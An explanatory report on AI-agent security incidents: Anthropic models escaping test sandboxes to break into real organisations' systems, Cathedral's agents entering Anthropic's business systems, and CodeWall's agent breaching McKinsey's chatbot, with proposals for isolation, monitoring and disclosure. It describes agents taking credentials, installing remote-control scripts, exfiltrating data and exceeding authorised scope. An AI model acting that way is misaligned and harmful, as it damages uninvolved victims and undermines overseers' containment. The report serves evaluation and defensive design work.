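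Irregular says the name clash shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most advanced models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise describes the incidents as a problem with the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic agrees. The choice of model also matters. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1.

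### The halt, the notices and the outside review

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. It identified the first three incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third when it published. By September it had notified everyone affected.

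Three days, including a weekend, is fairly quick for a company still working out what happened, but slow once it knows its model has taken someone's working credentials. A short warning on the first day would have let the owners replace the credentials while the investigation continued.

Anthropic resumed its internal tests with software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the run and alerts a person. On 31 August it announced that it had asked every outside organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, and that external tests had resumed under them. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. That makes accidents less likely, but *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that a hacking test without internet access may not represent a realistic threat, because real attackers are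 usually online.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't specify who controls publication. Anthropic could veto or redact a separate review that METR published in October, but it removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers expected different terms in future.

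### Dividing the work between developer and contractor

Neither company has described what its contract said about checking the connection. A clearer contract could assign the work like this:

| Task | Contractor | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tests every route to the internet before each evaluation | Repeats the test and makes the prompt match the result |
| Targets | Checks names, addresses and packages before each run | Approves the final list |
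| Stopping | Watches the network and ends any run that leaves the scope | Supplies a working quit command and can also end the run |
| Records | Keeps the network logs | Keeps the transcripts and reviews them during testing |
| Notice | Tells the developer at once | Warns the affected organisation the same day |

Both companies need to test isolation, because otherwise each can assume that the other has done it. Their tests also have to cover more than the computer where the model starts. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model went through the target machines. A check of the starting computer alone could have missed both routes.

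Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, because people keep registering new domains. The check should cover software packages as well as similar spellings, since Irregular says one model strayed to a site with a somewhat similar name. The contractor could register the names itself or use a domain ending such as .test, under which nobody can register names, although a model might recognise that as a sign of a test. Where the targets are rented cloud machines, the scope should list their exact addresses, because neighbouring addresses may belong to strangers.

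Anthropic now wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but the model may not follow it for long. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

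Software should therefore enforce the rules for stopping. A run should end if the model contacts an unapproved address, if its target goes offline, or if it finds evidence that a target is real. Waiting for someone to read the log afterwards is too slow, since the runs in these incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular says that monitoring is hard because ordinary hacking tests already look suspicious. The models' behaviour does, but any connection to the public internet during a sealed test is a clear reason to stop. A test that needs the internet requires a list of permitted destinations and a monitor that can block everything else.

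The contract can determine which company pays for a mistake, but it doesn't resolve the victims' claims or the problem of criminal intent that arose with OpenAI's agents.

### Data already taken

Neither company says in its account what happened to the credentials, email addresses and chat histories. Copies may remain in transcripts and network logs, and sharing those records with reviewers could create more. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcripts in its experiments and does not say whether it removed personal details first.

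The companies should lock the original records as evidence, use masked copies for research, and agree with each victim when to delete the rest. The contract should also forbid using the data for training or trying the credentials again.

Victims need a list of what the model changed as well as what it copied. The research model installed a remote-control script, Opus 4.6 altered a system's settings to make access easier, and Mythos 5 sent stolen credentials to a collection point it had set up. Testers shouldn't log back in to a victim's system to clean up without the owner's permission.

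## Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

AI agents from a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems three months after Anthropic found that its own models had broken into strangers' systems. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in the Trump administration, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October 2026. According to the draft, the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in business software from Anthropic's outside suppliers.

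Cathedral deliberately aimed its agents at Anthropic and says it did so under the company's bug bounty. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) therefore describes the programme as authorised. But Anthropic says Cathedral did not follow the rules, and a bounty gives permission only to testers who follow its rules.

### What the agents reached

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, gives the most detailed list of what the agents reached: meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers'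 messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours presumably cover only the route that worked and understate the total effort, though the extra days would hardly deter a real attacker.

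A spokesperson said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access "the same day". That could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If the latter, Anthropic may have had an alert for some time without acting on it. The company informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

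Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a major problem. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk almost everywhere and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better. His assessment doesn't settle whether Cathedral had permission to exploit the flaw.

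### Which systems the rules covered

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, including a service provider's, "even where under an Anthropic domain". Under the policy, testers should follow the third party's own disclosure arrangements instead.

The bounty rules that Anthropic posted on HackerOne on 7 May 2026 contain no such sentence. They refer to "Anthropic's systems" and to flaws in "our infrastructure and code". Anthropic has also closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne and directed testers to the bounty, so a tester could read the current rules without seeing the exclusion. But the older policy was still in use. In June, Anthropic's security contact file, which tells testers how to report a flaw, still linked to it.

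Cathedral could argue that Anthropic's personnel records are part of Anthropic's systems wherever the company stores them. The bounty rules support this argument a little, because they offer a discretionary $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix in coordination with Anthropic, so the company evidently expected some reports about other people's software. But that offer doesn't give testers permission to break into a supplier's systems. They can find flaws in a supplier's product without attacking the supplier, for instance by testing their own copy.

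Anthropic's reading of its supplier rules is the better one, although it should have repeated the exclusion in the bounty text. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents' failed attempts on its own software were the kind of testing the bounty invites, and Cathedral's permission became doubtful when the agents moved on to the business tools.

Anthropic could authorise a test of those tools if they ran on its own servers. But suppliers usually run sales and personnel software themselves, and in that case the agents were attacking the suppliers' computers. Cathedral has not named the suppliers, so outsiders can't tell where the tools ran.

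### Why a customer cannot authorise an attack on its supplier

A company that rents software has permission to use its own account. It can't give a tester permission to attack the supplier's servers or the other customers' records on them, because it doesn't own either.

Several companies use the software in which Cathedral found flaws, so an attack that exposes Anthropic's records might also expose another company's, or interrupt the service for everyone. Anthropic's promise not to sue doesn't bind the software's supplier.

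Cathedral says it notified the supplier and withheld the supplier's name for security reasons. Both steps protect the supplier's other customers, but notifying the supplier afterwards doesn't amount to permission. Anthropic accepts a similar limit on its own research. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, its principles for handling flaws it finds in other people's products, applies to closed-source software only where Anthropic has obtained authorisation.

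Excluding suppliers from a bounty leaves a gap in what it can find. Attackers choose the weakest route, while the bounty pays people to examine the systems the company already guards most closely. The company can close this gap by getting each supplier's written consent, ideally in the purchase contract, for tests on a separate account filled with invented records. Some suppliers also run their own bounties, which testers can join directly.

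A company can also list the outside applications connected to its systems, check what each one is allowed to read, and find out how quickly it could disconnect one, without asking anyone else.

### Proving a flaw without reading the records

Both of Anthropic's texts limit testers to the minimum needed to prove a flaw. Testers must avoid the content of communications and stored data, unless they come across it inadvertently, and must not download or keep any of it. They must respect the privacy of both employees and customers, which matters here because the pay records describe Anthropic's staff.

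Cathedral says that it kept access to the absolute minimum, following best practice in security research. Its access could meet the profession's standards and still break these rules. A tester who inadvertently comes across one Slack message has an excuse, but it is harder to see how anyone could inadvertently reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and discussions of advanced models.

But the bounty also gives testers a reason to go further, because it requires a "working proof of concept" and lets them combine several flaws "to demonstrate impact". Cathedral could argue that each system it entered needed separate proof. Whether that argument holds depends on how many records the agents opened, and neither side has published the logs.

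Testers can usually prove access while viewing much less data. In a database, table names and row counts show what is exposed without displaying anyone's details. In a messaging service, an account's permissions show what it could open. For a personnel system, the company can add a record for an invented employee and ask the tester to read only that one. A tester can also stop as soon as the system lets them in, send the company the exact time and steps, and let its staff confirm the rest. This is slower, and the tester has to trust the company not to play down the result, but it exposes the fewest records.

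AI agents make the rule against keeping data harder to follow. An agent reads what it finds, and its operators normally log each step so they can check it later. If the agent opens a page that shows a salary, the salary will probably end up in the log, and the company that runs the underlying model may receive it too. Operators who want to comply need software that masks such details before the agent reads them, or that ends the run at the first real record.

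### CodeWall and McKinsey's chatbot

In March 2026 another startup, CodeWall, announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall said the agent itself had suggested McKinsey as a target, partly because the firm had a public disclosure policy. The agent started without a password and used SQL injection through a part of the service that required no login. Within two hours it could read and change the chatbot's production database. CodeWall reported that the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

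McKinsey said that it fixed the flaw within hours and that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. This is compatible with CodeWall's figures, which describe the data the agent could reach rather than the data somebody opened.

Row counts are a good way to show the size of a leak without reading the data. However, CodeWall also described how the agent reacted when the first real employee identifier appeared. That identifier was enough to prove the flaw, so the rest of the work measured its severity. A firm might well want to know that, but its own staff can count the rows in its database.

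Permission was simpler than in Cathedral's case because Lilli was McKinsey's own tool, and the firm had the right to authorise tests of it. But a disclosure policy protects only the testing it describes, and an agent can't infer from the policy's existence which systems or methods it covers. A person should read the policy before the run starts and set the agent's limits to match. CodeWall could also use the database's permissions to show that the agent was able to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, without changing any of them.

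### The disputed report and the size of the risk

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to report truthfully everything it did in Anthropic's systems. After a break-in, the victim has to account for every unfamiliar login, and any login the tester doesn't report looks like a second intruder's. Anthropic's conclusion that nobody else used the flaws depends on being able to tell Cathedral's activity from everyone else's.

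The bounty rules try to make this easier by requiring testers to create any accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to the requests they send. Neither side has said whether Cathedral's agents did so, and a supplier who didn't know about the test might not have understood what the address or name meant.

Anthropic has not publicly listed the missing actions, so outsiders can't check the accusation. Any omission could have been accidental, because people who leave agents running for hours may not know everything the agents did. They can still hand over the complete log, with personal details masked.

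The two companies also disagree about what the break-in means for national security. Cathedral argues in its draft that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations, and it urges American companies to treat its findings as a warning. Anthropic says this overstates the risk.

The published accounts don't show that the agents could have gone on to reach the weights, so Cathedral's larger claim remains unproven. The intrusion was still serious because the Slack conversations were valuable in themselves. A foreign intelligence service would like to know what Anthropic's staff say about its advanced models, and could use pay details to choose which employees to bribe.

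Cathedral could hardly have proved it within the rules, because the agents would have had to continue after demonstrating the flaw. Anthropic could run the test itself by giving a red team the same access Cathedral obtained and seeing whether the team can reach a secret phrase stored beside the weights, as in the theft exercises that use no real weights.

Most of the people commenting on the break-in have a stake in how serious it looks. Cathedral sells security tools to businesses and the American government, so an alarming report is good for its business. 凤凰网 reports that it has raised $160 million and recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind", but the administration works with Cathedral and has clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has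 an interest in making the break-in look small.

Cathedral's motive may also matter, because the bounty rules require testers to work for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. People familiar with the test told the Post that Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. That motive would be a poor reason to withdraw protection, even if a strict reader could call it a second purpose, because the same reading would disqualify almost every security company that publicises its findings.

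### Publication, and changes since October

Testers may not tell the public or a third party about a flaw under the bounty rules until Anthropic gives written permission. Cathedral says it reported its findings through the programme earlier in October, so the Post's story followed less than four weeks later. By then the report had also circulated inside the government.

It is not publicly known who gave the Post the draft or whether Anthropic had agreed. If Cathedral shared it without written confirmation, that would be a clearer breach than the attack on the supplier's software, because the bounty rules explicitly require that confirmation. Warning the supplier is easier to defend, since the same rules include a promise never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other organisations.

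The rules set no date by which Anthropic must give its confirmation, though they also refer testers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Anthropic is stricter with other companies, and from 2027 will set a 30-day disclosure deadline for serious flaws it finds in their software, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The deadline is being shortened because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. That applies just as much to flaws in Anthropic's own systems, and a matching deadline in the bounty would give testers a reason to wait.

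No lawsuit or criminal charge over the test appears to have followed by early December. Cathedral can't be sure that none will, because Anthropic decides which testers its promise not to sue protects. Anthropic could now add the missing sentence about suppliers to the bounty rules, but the change would not apply to Cathedral's report, because flaws remain subject to the rules in force when testers disclose them.
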